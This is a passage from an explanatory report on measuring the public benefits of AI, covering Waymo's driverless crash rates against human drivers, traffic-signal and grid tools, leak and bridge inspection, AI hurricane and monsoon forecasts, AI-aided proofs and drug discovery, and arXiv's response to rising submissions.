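Some people have a good case but could never write a convincing appeal on their own, and for them a chatbot may be the most useful public-service tool. The share of complaints and appeals that succeed would help to separate this benefit from the burden of extra letters. If the number of appeals doubles and the same share succeed, twice as many people are getting a wrong decision corrected, and the office needs more staff. If appeals double but the number that succeed stays the same, AI has mainly lengthened the queue for everyone.

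## Operating records from roads, power and water

Driverless cars are the best-measured use of AI in the physical world because police forces, insurers and regulators have counted road crashes for decades. These records include injuries, so they directly measure effects on people's lives, which government offices rarely record for the people they serve. Traffic signals, power grids, water mains and bridges also produce records, but the comparisons based on them usually come from the operator or the vendor.

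A driverless car operates within a limited area with nobody at the wheel. Driver-assistance features in ordinary cars, such as General Motors' Super Cruise, still need an alert driver. Nearly all the public evidence on driverless cars comes from Waymo, a sister company of Google that runs taxis in several American cities using specialised driving software.

### Finding a fair human rate

As with the invented fleet in the first section, the calculation compares crashes per million miles, and the human rate is the harder one to work out. Police data can count crashes or crashed vehicles, and the second count is higher because most crashes involve more than one vehicle. According to Waymo, Americans had 1.9 police-reported crashes per million miles in 2022 but 3.3 crashed vehicles. A driverless fleet's crash rate includes each of its cars that crashes, so the right comparison is 3.3. Using 1.9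 would make the fleet look almost 80% worse than it is.

US government researchers estimate that roughly 60% of crashes that only damage property and 32% of those that injure someone go unreported to police, whereas driverless operators must report their crashes to the federal government. One way to correct for this is to raise the human crash rate. If 32% of injury crashes go unreported, the true number is the police figure divided by 0.68, or 47% higher.

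The definition of a crash differs as well. Until June 2025, federal rules made operators report contact that caused any damage, including a car scraping its underside while entering a car park. The threshold is now $1,000 of damage, but it does not apply if the driverless car hit something or no other vehicle was involved. Waymo (2025) stopped comparing minor crashes with human ones after this change, because no human data follow the same rule.

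Driving a mile on a freeway is less risky than driving a mile through a busy junction. Waymo's taxis have driven mostly on city streets, so a fair comparison uses a human crash rate that excludes freeways and, ideally, covers the same neighbourhoods.

### Waymo's figures

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. The counts below are calculated from the rates and percentages that Waymo publishes.

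| Crashes through June 2026 | Waymo | Expected from human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | about 58 | 95% fewer |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | about 80 | about 437 | 82% fewer |
| Any reported injury | about 183 | about 1,024 | 82% fewer |

All three rows cover crashes regardless of who was at fault, and they include injuries to people outside the Waymo. Crashes that injured pedestrians were 93% less common than expected, and those that injured cyclists were 86% less common, so people who never ride in a driverless taxi also benefit.

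The 95% reduction is based on only three crashes. A count of three could occur by chance if the long-run average were anywhere from about 0.6 to 8.8, so the data are compatible with a reduction of 85% to 99%. The 82% figures are more precise because they are based on more crashes.

Almost half of the injury crashes Waymo avoided were at junctions, where it had 15 with other vehicles against about 404 expected. The percentage reduction is smallest for rear-end crashes, with 88 against 169 expected. A careful driver has less control over being hit from behind than over hitting the car in front.

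The company calculates the human crash rate from police records and state mileage data for the counties where it operates, counting only passenger vehicles on ordinary streets. It gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most. For injury crashes, it also corrects for unreported crashes. Without that correction, the human rate would fall from 3.77 to about 2.56 per million miles, and the reduction in injury crashes would fall from 82% to about 74%. The human rates for serious injuries and airbag deployments have no such correction, so they may be too low.

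### The insurance institute's study

*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) is a study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that American car insurers fund. It removed crashes that a person would not have reported from the driverless count, instead of adding unreported crashes to the human count.

They started with 1,692 federal reports covering all companies from July 2021 to December 2024. Merging duplicates left 977 incidents, and dropping those that happened off public roads, under manual driving or without a real crash left 736. They read each description and judged whether a reasonable person would have told the police, ignoring the car's expensive sensors and company branding. The answer was yes or maybe for 159 incidents (22%), of which 64 involved Waymo cars with no driver, over about 50 million miles.

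| Area | Waymo crashes | Waymo, per million miles | People, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 31 | 1.10 | 4.63 | 76% fewer |
| San Francisco | 25 | 1.56 | 2.40 | 35% fewer |
| Los Angeles | 6 | 1.16 | 4.01 | 71% fewer |
| Austin | 2 | 3.60 | 3.48 | 3–4% more |
| All four | 64 | 1.28 | 4.06 | 68% fewer |

The overall result is solid, with a 95% interval of 60% to 75% fewer crashes. The Austin result is almost uninformative because it rests on so few crashes. Waymo had two there in half a million miles, compared with 1.9 expected at the human rate. One fewer crash would have changed the result to a 48% reduction.

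Judging crashes from written descriptions is subjective, and the companies wrote the descriptions. The three researchers therefore required at least two of them to agree, and counted every "maybe" against Waymo. They also checked their verdicts against signs of police involvement, which appeared in 68% of the crashes they marked as reportable and 16% of the rest.

### Why 68% and 82% are compatible

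Most of the gap exists because the figures count different crashes. The 68% covers all reportable crashes, including minor ones that only dent a door, while Waymo's headline figures cover crashes that caused injuries or set off airbags. When Teoh and colleagues looked only at injury crashes, they found a reduction of 81%, close to Waymo's 82%. Their figure could be somewhat too high, because the level of injury was unknown in seven of the 64 Waymo crashes. If all seven had injured someone, the reduction would be about 72%.

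The periods differ too. The institute's data stop at the end of 2024, before more than four-fifths of Waymo's miles to date.

The two comparisons differ most for San Francisco, where human drivers have 6.71 injury crashes per million miles in Waymo's and 1.27 in the institute's. The correction for unreported crashes accounts for a factor of about 1.5 in this fivefold difference. Much of the rest probably comes from geography. The institute used the whole urban area, including Oakland and other places where Waymo did not operate, whereas Waymo weighted the rate towards the dense streets its taxis use.

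The institute's method probably understates Waymo's safety in San Francisco, since city-centre streets are harder to drive than the average street in the region. According to Waymo, California police also under-record crashes that only damage property, which would further lower the recorded human crash rate. But Waymo's method has more steps, and the company's own researchers helped to design them. The 35% is a cautious lower figure, and Waymo's reported 90% reduction in injury crashes in the city depends heavily on the weighting.

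Insurance claims provide a way to check the safety of driverless cars without police reports. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises a comparison over 25.3 million Waymo miles. Injury claims were 92% lower than for human drivers in general, and 90% lower than for people in recent cars with modern safety features. The second figure makes it unlikely that the gain comes only from comparing new cars with old ones. However, Waymo took part in the study, and claims can take years to settle.

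Together these studies support an estimate of roughly 70% to 80% fewer injury crashes on city streets. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports that the finding holds "on a limited scale".

### Deaths

The data cannot show whether robotaxis are safer than human drivers on the most important outcome, deaths. Zipper (January 2026) pointed out in *We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers* that Waymo cars had been in two fatal crashes in about 127 million miles, although neither was directly Waymo's fault. That is one fatal crash for every 64 million miles, whereas Americans drive around 80 million miles for each death.

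The comparison again counts vehicles in fatal crashes on one side and people killed on the other. Human drivers in the institute's study were in 4,895 fatal crashes over 222 billion miles on the same kinds of street, or 2.2 per 100 million miles. At that rate, human drivers would have been in about 2.8 fatal crashes over 127 million miles. The actual count of two is slightly lower, but far too small to show a difference either way.

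Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University whom Zipper interviewed, estimated that a clear answer would take about 2 billion miles. Waymo drove about 51 million miles from April to June 2026, and at that pace it would need eight or nine more years. Waymo accepts that it has too few miles to judge deaths separately and groups them with serious injuries.

### Empty cars and added traffic

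An empty taxi has no occupants who could be injured in a crash. About half of Waymo's miles in California are driven empty, according to Zipper, and Waymo cars were empty in 31 of the 64 crashes in the institute's study.

Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, examined how empty cars affect injury rates in 167 driverless crashes from several companies, all serious enough to involve an injury, a tow or an airbag. Someone was hurt in 44% of the crashes when the driverless car had people in it and 14% when it was empty, compared with 66% of similar crashes involving human drivers. Empty cars accounted for about 42% of the apparent gap in severity between driverless and human crashes. If every Waymo had carried a passenger and injuries had risen in the same proportion, the 82% reduction in injury crashes would shrink to about 72%. This estimate is rough because occupied trips may differ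 from empty ones in route and time of day.

Waymo replies that airbags inflate whether or not anyone is in the car, and airbag crashes are also 82% lower. Empty seats therefore cannot explain most of the difference.

Empty miles still matter if they add traffic. Zipper calculates that if driverless cars were 20% safer but increased total driving by 30%, crashes would rise by 4%. A 25% increase in driving would cancel the 20% safety gain. For the institute's 68% gain, the break-even increase is about 210%, which means more than three driverless miles for every mile people used to drive. Waymo puts the break-even increase at about 80%, which understates its own case. Added traffic is a much stronger objection where the new passengers would otherwise have taken a train or bus, because public transport is very safe.

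### Who caused the remaining crashes

*Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* (2026), from the newsletter Understanding AI, reviews Waymo's reports on 78 crashes between August 2025 and March 2026 that injured someone or set off an airbag. In 48 of them, another vehicle hit a Waymo from behind, and in another 24, someone hit a Waymo from a different direction. Only a handful left open whether the Waymo had contributed. The reports are Waymo's own accounts, though its cars also record video.

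Jang found the same pattern without relying on the companies' wording. From the recorded point of impact in rear-end crashes, Jang estimated that driverless cars were about an eighth as likely as human drivers to be the one that hit the other vehicle. A much smaller share of driverless crashes than of human ones also involved a turn across oncoming traffic. The method doesn't require mileage data, so it covers every company, but it can't be used to estimate how often any of them crash.

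Waymo's mistakes are often failures to move. In October 2025 one of its cars took a wrong turn onto a freeway and stopped in a traffic lane. A driver swerving around it hit a pickup truck, which fell more than 15 feet off the road. In Arizona, a Waymo stayed parked on a teenager's foot for more than eight minutes. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, many Waymos stopped and blocked junctions.

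Waymo's published crash rate excludes the freeway crash because it covers only city streets and only crashes in which something touched the Waymo. The contact rule is reasonable, since police data also leave out vehicles that nobody touched, but it excludes harm that a car causes without contact, which may be more typical of driverless cars than of human drivers. A study of traffic and emergency-service delays around stopped driverless cars would measure harm that the crash rate misses.

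### Remote helpers, new software and other companies

Critics also object that people in remote centres help the cars when the software has trouble. The safety figures already include the effect of that help, so the objection matters more for forecasts. If Waymo gave each helper more cars to look after, its past record might not predict its future safety.

Software updates raise a similar doubt, and Koopman argues that companies should restart their crash counts after each major update. Waymo (2026) published totals in June that ran to the end of March. Subtracting those from the newer totals gives a rough figure for the latest quarter of about 28 injury crashes in 51 million miles, or 0.55 per million, compared with about 0.70 before. Later corrections to the records could change both figures, but there is no sign that safety has declined.

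Waymo's results do not show how safe other companies' cars are. A rival, Cruise, closed in December 2024, after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian about 20 feet in 2023. Tesla blacks out most of the useful information in its crash reports, and only Waymo publishes enough mileage to calculate a crash rate. In China, Apollo Go announced more than 118 million driverless miles, but the government releases no crash data. Some of these companies may be as safe as Waymo, but the public lacks the data to check.

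The average human driver is the right comparison for measuring what the public has gained from self-driving cars, because that is who would otherwise be driving. It is a modest standard, as Streetsblog SF's *Waymo Surpasses The Way-Too-Low Human Driver Safety Bar* (2026) argues, since the average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. Teoh and colleagues agree that a lower crash rate does not by itself make a fleet "safe".

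### A large effect on very few miles

Waymo drove about one in every 19,000 miles that Americans drove in the 12 months to the middle of 2026. It had driven 96 million miles by the middle of 2025, according to Understanding AI's *Very few of Waymo's most serious crashes were Waymo's fault*, so it drove about 175 million in the following 12 months. Americans drove 3,323.8 billion miles in 2025, and slightly more in the first half of 2026 than a year earlier, according to the Federal Highway Administration's *Traffic Volume Trends* (2026). That makes about 3.34 trillion miles for the same 12 months.

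| | Waymo, July 2025 to June 2026 | United States | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miles driven | 175 million | 3.34 trillion | 0.005% |
| Injury crashes prevented, at Waymo's rates | about 540 | 3.07 million vehicles in injury crashes, 2024 | 0.018% |
| Injury crashes prevented, at the institute's rates | about 210 | same | 0.007% |

The National Safety Council (NSC) reproduces the national figure from government data. The figure counts vehicles, as Waymo does, but leaves out unreported crashes, which Waymo's estimate includes, so 0.018% is somewhat too high.

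The effect on deaths is smaller still. An estimated 36,640 people died on American roads in 2025, according to DOT's *The Impact of Motor Vehicle Crashes*. At the national average rate, 175 million miles of driving would involve about two deaths, so even a fleet that never crashed over that distance would have prevented only about two.

If driverless cars have 82% fewer injury crashes per mile, they would have to drive about 1.2% of all miles, or 41 billion a year, to cut injury crashes nationwide by 1%. That is about 230 times Waymo's recent total, or nearly eight doublings. Waymo's growth has not been especially fast lately; it reported driving over 4 million miles a week in both March and June 2026.

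Any effect of driverless taxis on crash totals should show up first in single cities. In the spring of 2026, Waymo was driving in the Bay Area at a rate of about 61 million miles a year, roughly 0.6% of the region's driving outside freeways. That would lower injury crashes there by about half a percent, which ordinary year-to-year changes would hide. National road deaths fell by 4.3% in 2024, according to NHTSA's *Overview of Motor Vehicle Traffic Crashes In 2024* (2026), but driverless taxis can have contributed almost nothing to that decline.

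### Traffic signals

Better signal timing could benefit every driver in a city without anyone buying a new car. Surtrac, a specialised system from Carnegie Mellon University, plans the signals at each junction separately, using the traffic detected there, and sends each plan to neighbouring junctions. Stephen Smith and colleagues tested it in 2012 at nine junctions in Pittsburgh by driving set routes under the old timings and then under Surtrac. Journeys took about 25% less time and waiting fell by about 40%.

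These are outcomes for drivers, which most infrastructure projects don't measure. But the developers ran the test themselves, in one small area, and simply updating the old timings might have achieved part of the gain. Faster streets can also attract more traffic over the following months, which a short test would miss.

Google's Green Light uses driving data from Google Maps to suggest new traffic-light timings, which city engineers can accept or reject. In 2023 Google said early figures showed up to 30% fewer stops and 10% lower emissions at junctions. These are the company's own estimates of the best result, not the typical one, and they apply only to junctions, not whole journeys. If a driver spends 2 minutes of a 20-minute trip at adjusted junctions, cutting that time by 30% saves 36 seconds.

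New traffic signal timings are unusually easy to test properly because a city can switch back to the old ones. It could run the old and new timings on randomly chosen days for a few months and compare journey times, crashes and pedestrians' waits. It would need to measure pedestrians' waits separately because timings that keep cars moving can make people on foot wait longer.

### Power grids and connection queues

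Grid operators must match supply with demand minute by minute, so better forecasts of wind and sunshine are useful. In 2019 DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, announced that its forecasts had raised the value of electricity from 700 megawatts of Google's wind power by roughly 20%. The system predicted output 36 hours ahead so that wind farms could promise deliveries in advance.

The 20% figure is relative to making no advance promises. Wind farms can also make promises using ordinary weather forecasts, so the figure does not show what the AI added. It also measures the value of the power to the seller, not whether households paid less. AI's own demand for electricity could raise household bills, as the section on national statistics discusses.

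Shortening connection queues may offer a larger gain. Before a new solar or wind farm can connect, the grid operator must study its effects on the grid. According to Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, about 2,300 gigawatts of American projects were waiting at the end of 2024, more than the combined capacity of the country's existing power plants. Projects completed in recent years typically took about five years from application to operation.

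PJM, which runs the grid for 13 eastern and midwestern states and Washington, D.C., announced in 2025 that it would work with Google and Tapestry, a project of Google's parent company, to use AI to speed up the review of requests to connect new power plants. The announcement described goals but reported no measured savings. MISO, the operator for much of the central United States, has reported that automated software from Pearl Street Technologies repeated in about ten days a study that had originally taken nearly two years. That software mainly simulates the grid, so it is only loosely an example of AI.

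Repeating a finished study is a good test of speed because the operator can check the new answers against the old. But studies are only one part of a project. Suppose a project takes two years of studies and three years of permits, finance and construction. Cutting the studies to a month would shorten the total from five years to just over three, a real gain but far smaller than the headline ratio. Many applicants also withdraw, so a shorter queue might mostly produce quicker refusals. The best measure of public benefit is how many months new plants take to deliver power, compared with regions that kept the old method.

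### Leaks, roads and bridges

Water companies in England lose about a fifth of the water they supply through leaks. Several vendors sell AI that detects leaks from the sound of water escaping from pipes. One of them, the British company FIDO Tech, advertises accuracy above 90%.

That level of accuracy can still lead to a lot of wasted digging. Suppose a company listens at 10,000 points, 100 of which have a leak, and the system is right 92% of the time both where there is a leak and where there isn't. It finds 92 leaks but also raises 792 false alarms, so only about one alarm in ten is real. The company needs a second check before it sends a crew, and the saving depends on how quickly the crew arrives.

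Independent tests of leak detection have mostly used simulated networks. In a 2020 competition called BattLeDIM, 18 teams searched for hidden leaks in data from an invented town, and the organisers scored them on the value of the water saved minus the cost of sending repair crews. That scoring is sensible, but it measures capability on simulated data rather than water saved in a real network. Water companies could measure the real benefit with data they already collect. They meter the flow into each district at night, when most people are asleep and much of the flow is leakage. A company could use the AI in a randomly chosen half of its districts and compare night flow between the two halves a year later.

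In San José, California, officials said in 2025 that cameras on city vehicles identified potholes correctly 97% of the time. The cameras may find potholes before residents complain, but journeys improve only once the city repairs them. A better measure would be the time from damage to repair on streets the cameras inspect, compared with streets that rely on complaints.

In a study that the Federal Highway Administration published in 2001, 49 state inspectors examined the same bridges and correctly identified signs of cracking in only about 4% of weld inspections. AI that examines drone photographs could therefore be useful even if it missed many cracks. A fair test would compare inspectors with and without the software on the same bridges, and check both groups' findings against a physical examination of the metal. Bridge collapses are too rare to use as the outcome, so the practical measures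 are serious defects found earlier and emergency closures avoided.

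## Weather forecasts and scientific knowledge

Storm forecasts and mathematical proofs are public goods in the strict sense, so one improvement can help people everywhere, whereas a leak detector helps one water company's customers. AI has recently improved forecasts and added to mathematics very quickly. The forecasts are much easier to judge than the mathematics, because everyone finds out within days whether they were right.

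### How to score a hurricane forecast

The National Hurricane Center (NHC), the US agency that forecasts tropical storms in the Atlantic and eastern Pacific, publishes a new forecast for each storm every six hours, predicting its position and wind speed at set times up to five days ahead. After the season, analysts reconstruct each storm's path and wind speeds and measure each forecast's errors. Track error is the distance between the predicted and actual positions, and intensity error is the difference between the predicted and actual wind speeds.

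Some storms are easier to predict than others, so analysts also compare each error with that of a simple model, which knows only how past storms behaved and how the current one has been moving. Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues (2026), in *Forecast Verification Report*, give the formula:

skill = 100 × (e_b − e_f) / e_b

Here e_f is the forecast's error and e_b is the simple model's. In 2025 the official two-day Atlantic forecasts missed by an average of 99 km and had a skill of 72%, so the simple model must have missed by about 350 km.

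To compare two forecasters fairly, analysts have to use the same storms at the same times. The official five-day error in 2025 was 300 km in the Atlantic but 185 km in the eastern Pacific, so a model that covered mostly Pacific storms would look more accurate than it was. Many models finish running after the official forecast has gone out, so analysts score the previous run, adjusted to the storm's latest position.

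### Google DeepMind's model against the official forecast

Traditional weather models use supercomputers to solve the equations that govern the atmosphere. Google DeepMind's WeatherNext Cyclones instead learned patterns from decades of weather data and records of nearly 5,000 storms. It forecasts both everyday weather and storms worldwide. It can produce a 15-day forecast in less than a minute, so forecasters can run it many times to see the range of possible outcomes.

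In *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI*, Alet, Andersson and colleagues (2026) tested an AI model on storms from 2023 and 2024, training each year's version only on data from earlier years. Its five-day forecasts of a storm's position were off by 230 km on average, compared with 370 km for the leading physics-based system, a European one. The European system was that accurate only about 3.75 days ahead, so the AI model gave roughly 30 hours more warning. It also forecast wind speed better than a specialised American hurricane model. Its three-day forecasts were about as good as earlier models' two-day forecasts, a gain that had previously taken about a decade.

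The official forecast is a harder test, because human specialists prepare it after looking at many models.

| Season | Storm's path | Storm's strength |
|---|---|---|
| Atlantic, 2025 | DeepMind slightly better up to three days ahead | About equal |
| Eastern Pacific, 2025 | DeepMind better from two to five days ahead | Official forecast among the best at every range |
| Atlantic and Pacific, to 6 September 2026 | DeepMind better, by up to 30% at five days | About equal |

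The 2026 figures come from an analysis by James Franklin, a former branch chief at the hurricane center, which Michael Lowry reported in Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026). Franklin and Cangialosi, who score the forecasts, also co-authored the model's research paper with Alet. The scoring rules are public and leave little room for favouritism, but a check by someone outside the project would still be useful.

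The 30% figure also comes from an unusual year. According to NOAA's *Hurricane season wrap-up* (2026), the Atlantic had only one hurricane, Isaias, and it arrived in October. So every hurricane in Franklin's comparison was in the Pacific.

*How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* (Meszaros, 2026) reports that conventional models first predicted Isaias would head towards Louisiana, while DeepMind's model predicted from the start that it would hit the western Florida Panhandle, where it came ashore. But a single storm is weak evidence, and other examples favour the older models. Bloomberg's *AI Lost Out to Traditional Models in Forecasting NYC's Blizzard* (2026) reports that before New York's blizzard in February 2026, a long-running US model consistently predicted a major hit while AI systems were less certain.

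DeepMind's results do not apply to every AI weather model either. The European weather centre's AI model predicted storm paths well in 2025, but its forecasts of storm strength were worse than historical averages. *Improving tropical cyclone intensity forecasts with a simple AI correction* (Maier-Gerber, Cook and colleagues, 2026) describes a persistent tendency among AI models to underestimate storm strength. The centre's new correction cut the error to about a third in tests on 2025 storms, but it does not yet cover the sets of many forecasts that professionals prefer.

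### How far forecasters rely on it

The hurricane center began using AI models in late June 2025. In 2026 it added DeepMind's model to some of its consensus aids, which average the forecasts of several models, according to its operations chief, Dan Brown, in eNCA's *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026). Averaging works because models make different mistakes. If one model puts a storm 60 km too far east and another puts it 40 km too far west, their average is 10 km off. When Alet and colleagues added the AI model to the center's standard averages for past storms, track errors fell by 28% on average and wind-speed errors by 6%.

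People still make the final forecast, partly to keep it consistent. Computer models' predictions can swing back and forth every six hours, but a county can't easily reverse an evacuation once it has started. For example, when Hurricane Lowell brushed Hawaii in September 2026, DeepMind's model had the smallest average error, but its predicted path jumped about while the official forecast moved steadily east. Franklin thought the official forecast had settled on the right track sooner.

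The National Weather Service's *A Q&A with NHC Science Operation Officer Wallace Hogsett* describes the official forecast as more skilful and consistent than any individual model. The claim about consistency is well supported, but the National Hurricane Center's 2025 figures show that the claim about skill is out of date for storm tracks. The AI's five-day error, up to 30% smaller, is a strong reason to give it more weight at long range, when there is still time to change a forecast gradually.

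The AI also depends on older public investments. Each DeepMind forecast starts from the European centre's estimate of the current state of the atmosphere, which the centre builds from worldwide observations. A government that cut its satellites or weather balloons because it had AI would make the AI's forecasts worse. According to Google DeepMind's *WeatherNext* (2026), DeepMind released the model's code and trained parameters for free in August, so a weather service without a supercomputer could now run it.

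### From a better forecast to less harm

Better forecasts prevent harm only if people act on them. A common model of that decision compares the cost of protection, C, with the loss it would prevent, L. Protection saves money on average when the probability of damage is greater than C/L. A shop owner who can spend $1,000 on shutters to prevent $20,000 of damage should put them up if the chance of damaging winds is above 5%.

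Alet and colleagues used this rule to calculate the "economic value" of their forecasts, which is the share of a perfect forecast's savings that a user would get by following the rule. DeepMind's model scored higher than the European system at every ratio of cost to loss. This measure is a useful test of the probabilities, but it assumes that people follow the rule.

Molina and Rudik (2024) estimate in *The Social Value of Hurricane Forecasts* that forecast improvements since 2007 have cut the total cost of hurricanes by 19%, or $2 billion per storm. They studied the 31 hurricanes that hit the continental United States between 2005 and 2022. Counties with a forecast of hurricane-force winds received $36 million more in federal money for protection than counties with a milder forecast. Among counties with similar wind and rain, damage was $220 million higher per county where the forecast wind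 speed was 10 metres per second too low than where the forecast was perfect.

The dollar figure is uncertain. An earlier draft, by Molina and Rudik (2023), reported the same 19% but put the saving at $5 billion per hurricane. That draft described its sample as major hurricanes, so adding weaker storms may explain some of the change.

DeepMind's decade of progress probably saves less than the roughly $1.3 billion per hurricane implied by scaling down the $2 billion saved by 15 years of earlier improvement. DeepMind's gain is over other models, and the public already had an official forecast that was better than most of them. Wind also causes only about 40% of hurricane damage, and flooding causes the rest. Alet and colleagues leave rainfall and storm surge, the seawater that a storm pushes ashore, to future work.

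Better forecasts of a storm's track should still have some value on their own. The economist Andrew Martinez found that a storm did more damage when forecasters were further off about where it would land, even 12 hours beforehand, and estimated that forecast improvements since 1970 had saved about $82 billion.

Everyday forecasts may matter more than hurricane forecasts because everyone uses them. Shrader, Bakkensen and Lemoine (2023), in *Fatal Errors*, estimate that making routine US forecasts 50% more accurate would save 2,200 lives a year. According to IZA World of Labor, they compared deaths after accurate and inaccurate day-ahead forecasts in every US county from 2005 to 2017. Deaths rose when the weather was more extreme than forecast but did not fall when it was milder, so the two kinds of error do not cancel out, and reducing both saves lives. Forecasters have yet to make that 50%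 improvement, so the 2,200 lives can't be counted as a benefit of AI.

Hurricane Melissa did great harm despite a good forecast. Four days before it struck Jamaica in October 2025, the official track forecast was off by only about 20 km, according to NOAA, and DeepMind's model did as well or slightly better over the storm's life. Michigan Public's *As the 2025 Atlantic hurricane season ends* (2025) reported that Melissa still killed dozens of people and destroyed many neighbourhoods. DeepMind credits its model with helping the National Hurricane Center warn Jamaica early. The early warning probably helped, but the number of lives saved is unknown without an estimate of how many people would have died with a later one.

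### Monsoon forecasts for Indian farmers

Farmers without irrigation can lose their seed if they sow after early showers and the rain then stops. In 2025 India's agriculture ministry texted about 38 million farmers AI forecasts of when the monsoon would reach their area, up to four weeks ahead. The forecasts combined Google's NeuralGCM, which mixes physics with machine learning, the European centre's AI model and historical rainfall records. The ministry reported that the forecasts had correctly predicted a long pause in the monsoon's advance that year.

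In telephone surveys in two states, between 31% and 52% of farmers said they had changed their plans, for instance by sowing at a different time. Some would have done so anyway after looking at the sky or listening to the radio, and the surveys had no comparison group to show how many.

A randomized trial by Fiona Burlig and colleagues, *Long-Range Forecasts as Climate Adaptation* (2024), gives better evidence that farmers respond to forecasts. They gave forecasts of the monsoon's arrival to farmers in some of 250 villages in Telangana. Farmers whose forecast was worse than they expected planted less land, and those whose forecast was better spent more on seed, fertiliser and other inputs. The forecasts came from an older statistical method, so the trial shows that farmers use forecasts they trust but doesn't show that AI forecasts raise their incomes.

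| Step | US hurricanes | Indian monsoon |
|---|---|---|
| AI forecasts are more accurate | Measured over several seasons | Tested on past years and one live season |
| People act on forecasts | Measured for older forecasts | Measured in a trial of older forecasts; only surveys for AI |
| Less harm or higher income | Estimated for older forecasts | Not measured for AI |

Text messages are so cheap that the program does not need a large effect to be worthwhile. If it cost $1 million, an average gain of three cents per farmer would cover it. But a wrong forecast could make a family lose a season's seed, so accuracy in each district matters more than average accuracy nationwide. The ministry could measure both gains and losses by sending the forecasts to randomly chosen villages first and comparing their harvests with those of other villages.

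### Mathematical proofs that anyone can use

In 2026 AI settled some of the best-known open questions in mathematics. The Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 statement about how the prime numbers are distributed, was proved with AI in November. Scott Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (2026) describes the proof of the Unique Games Conjecture that OpenAI released in October. The conjecture concerns problems that computers cannot solve even approximately in a reasonable time. Anyone can read and use such results for free.

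Few people will notice any difference from these results yet. Mathematicians had already built many results on the assumption that the Riemann hypothesis was true, so the proof makes those results certain without changing how engineers use them. The Unique Games result mostly shows which improvements programmers should not look for. That can save researchers years of wasted effort, but it does not improve solutions to practical problems such as planning delivery routes.

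A method can be faster by too little to matter in practice. One standard problem is to determine whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero. The usual method takes about n² steps for a list of n numbers. *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP...* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) presents a method that takes about n^1.9992 steps, based on a proof by an internal Anthropic model. For a list of a billion numbers, that saves less than 2% of the steps, and the new method's overhead would probably cancel the saving. The result still matters because many computer scientists had assumed no such improvement was possible.

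Mathematical results can take decades to become useful, and people may not find them even when they are freely available. In 1917 Johann Radon published the mathematics for reconstructing an object from measurements along lines through it, which is what a CT scanner does with X-rays. Allan Cormack, who shared a Nobel Prize for the scanner, worked out a solution independently and learned of Radon's paper only later. AI could shorten that delay by finding the old result for an engineer who needs it. Models that can prove hard theorems may also become useful before the theorems do, if engineers apply them to practical problems.

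### Medicines that AI helped to discover

New knowledge can improve health more directly through medicines. New medicines are usually patented, but the science behind them can be a public good, like DeepMind's free database of more than 200 million predicted protein structures.

Two drug candidates had advanced furthest by the end of 2025. One was zasocitinib, a psoriasis pill from a program that used physics simulations and machine learning to choose among possible molecules, so some researchers would call it computer-designed rather than AI-discovered. In December 2025 its owner, Takeda, reported success in two late-stage trials and was preparing to apply for approval. More than half of the patients who took the pill had at least a 90% improvement in their skin after 16 weeks.

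Rentosertib is more clearly a product of AI, because Insilico Medicine used AI both to choose the protein to target and to design the molecule. The drug is meant to treat idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs and usually kills within a few years. In a 12-week trial of 71 patients in China, published in *Nature Medicine* in 2025, patients on the highest dose could breathe out an average of 98 millilitres more air than at the start, while those on a placebo could breathe out 20 millilitres less. Only 18 patients took that dose, and the trial was mainly a test of safety. A larger and longer trial is needed to show whether the drug slows the disease or extends lives.

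By the end of 2025, no regulator had approved a medicine discovered by AI. Several earlier candidates had failed, including a skin cream from the British company BenevolentAI and a Recursion drug for malformed blood vessels in the brain. Madura Jayatunga and colleagues (2024) counted 24 AI-discovered molecules that had completed the first phase of human trials, and 21 had succeeded. In the second phase, which tests whether a drug works, 4 of 10 succeeded. The usual rate is about 3 in 10. With only 10 drugs, the 95% confidence interval for the AI-discovered molecules runs from 12% to 74%, so AI might have made success in the second phase much more likely or less likely.

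AI has helped patients by finding a new use for an existing medicine. In February 2020, BenevolentAI researchers used their AI system to search for approved drugs that might treat COVID-19 and suggested baricitinib, an arthritis pill. The British RECOVERY trial later randomized 8,156 hospital patients. About 12% of those who received baricitinib died within 28 days, compared with 14% of those who did not. US regulators approved the drug for COVID-19 in 2022. Doctors might have tried baricitinib without AI, but this is one of the few cases in which a randomized trial has confirmed that a treatment suggested by AI saved lives.

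Existing drugs reach patients faster because doctors already know a lot about their safety. A new drug has to go through years of trials, however quickly AI designs it. If a drug takes 12 years to develop and four of those are spent finding the molecule, cutting the four years to one would bring it to patients after nine years. A higher success rate in trials would help more, because most drugs that companies test in people never reach patients.

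### Too many papers to read

AI also makes research papers easier to write. Scientists in many fields post their papers on arXiv, a free online server, before or instead of publishing them in journals. On 1 October 2026, arXiv limited each submitter to two papers a month, a measure it described as a stopgap in its notice, *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*. Monthly submissions had roughly doubled in two years, to 40,363 in September, and moderators were seeing more "thin papers of narrow scope".

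Submissions rose about 4% in October, to 42,152, *Times Higher Education* reported. That is slightly faster than the average of 3% a month needed to double submissions in two years, so the limit had no obvious effect in its first month. It may never have a large one, because most researchers write far fewer than 24 papers a year. If 20,000 people who used to post one paper a month started posting two, the monthly total would rise by 20,000 without anyone exceeding the limit.

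Papers are a public good, but the people who check and read them have limited time. Spending ten minutes on each of September's papers would take moderators about 6,700 hours, which is a month of full-time work for more than 40 people.

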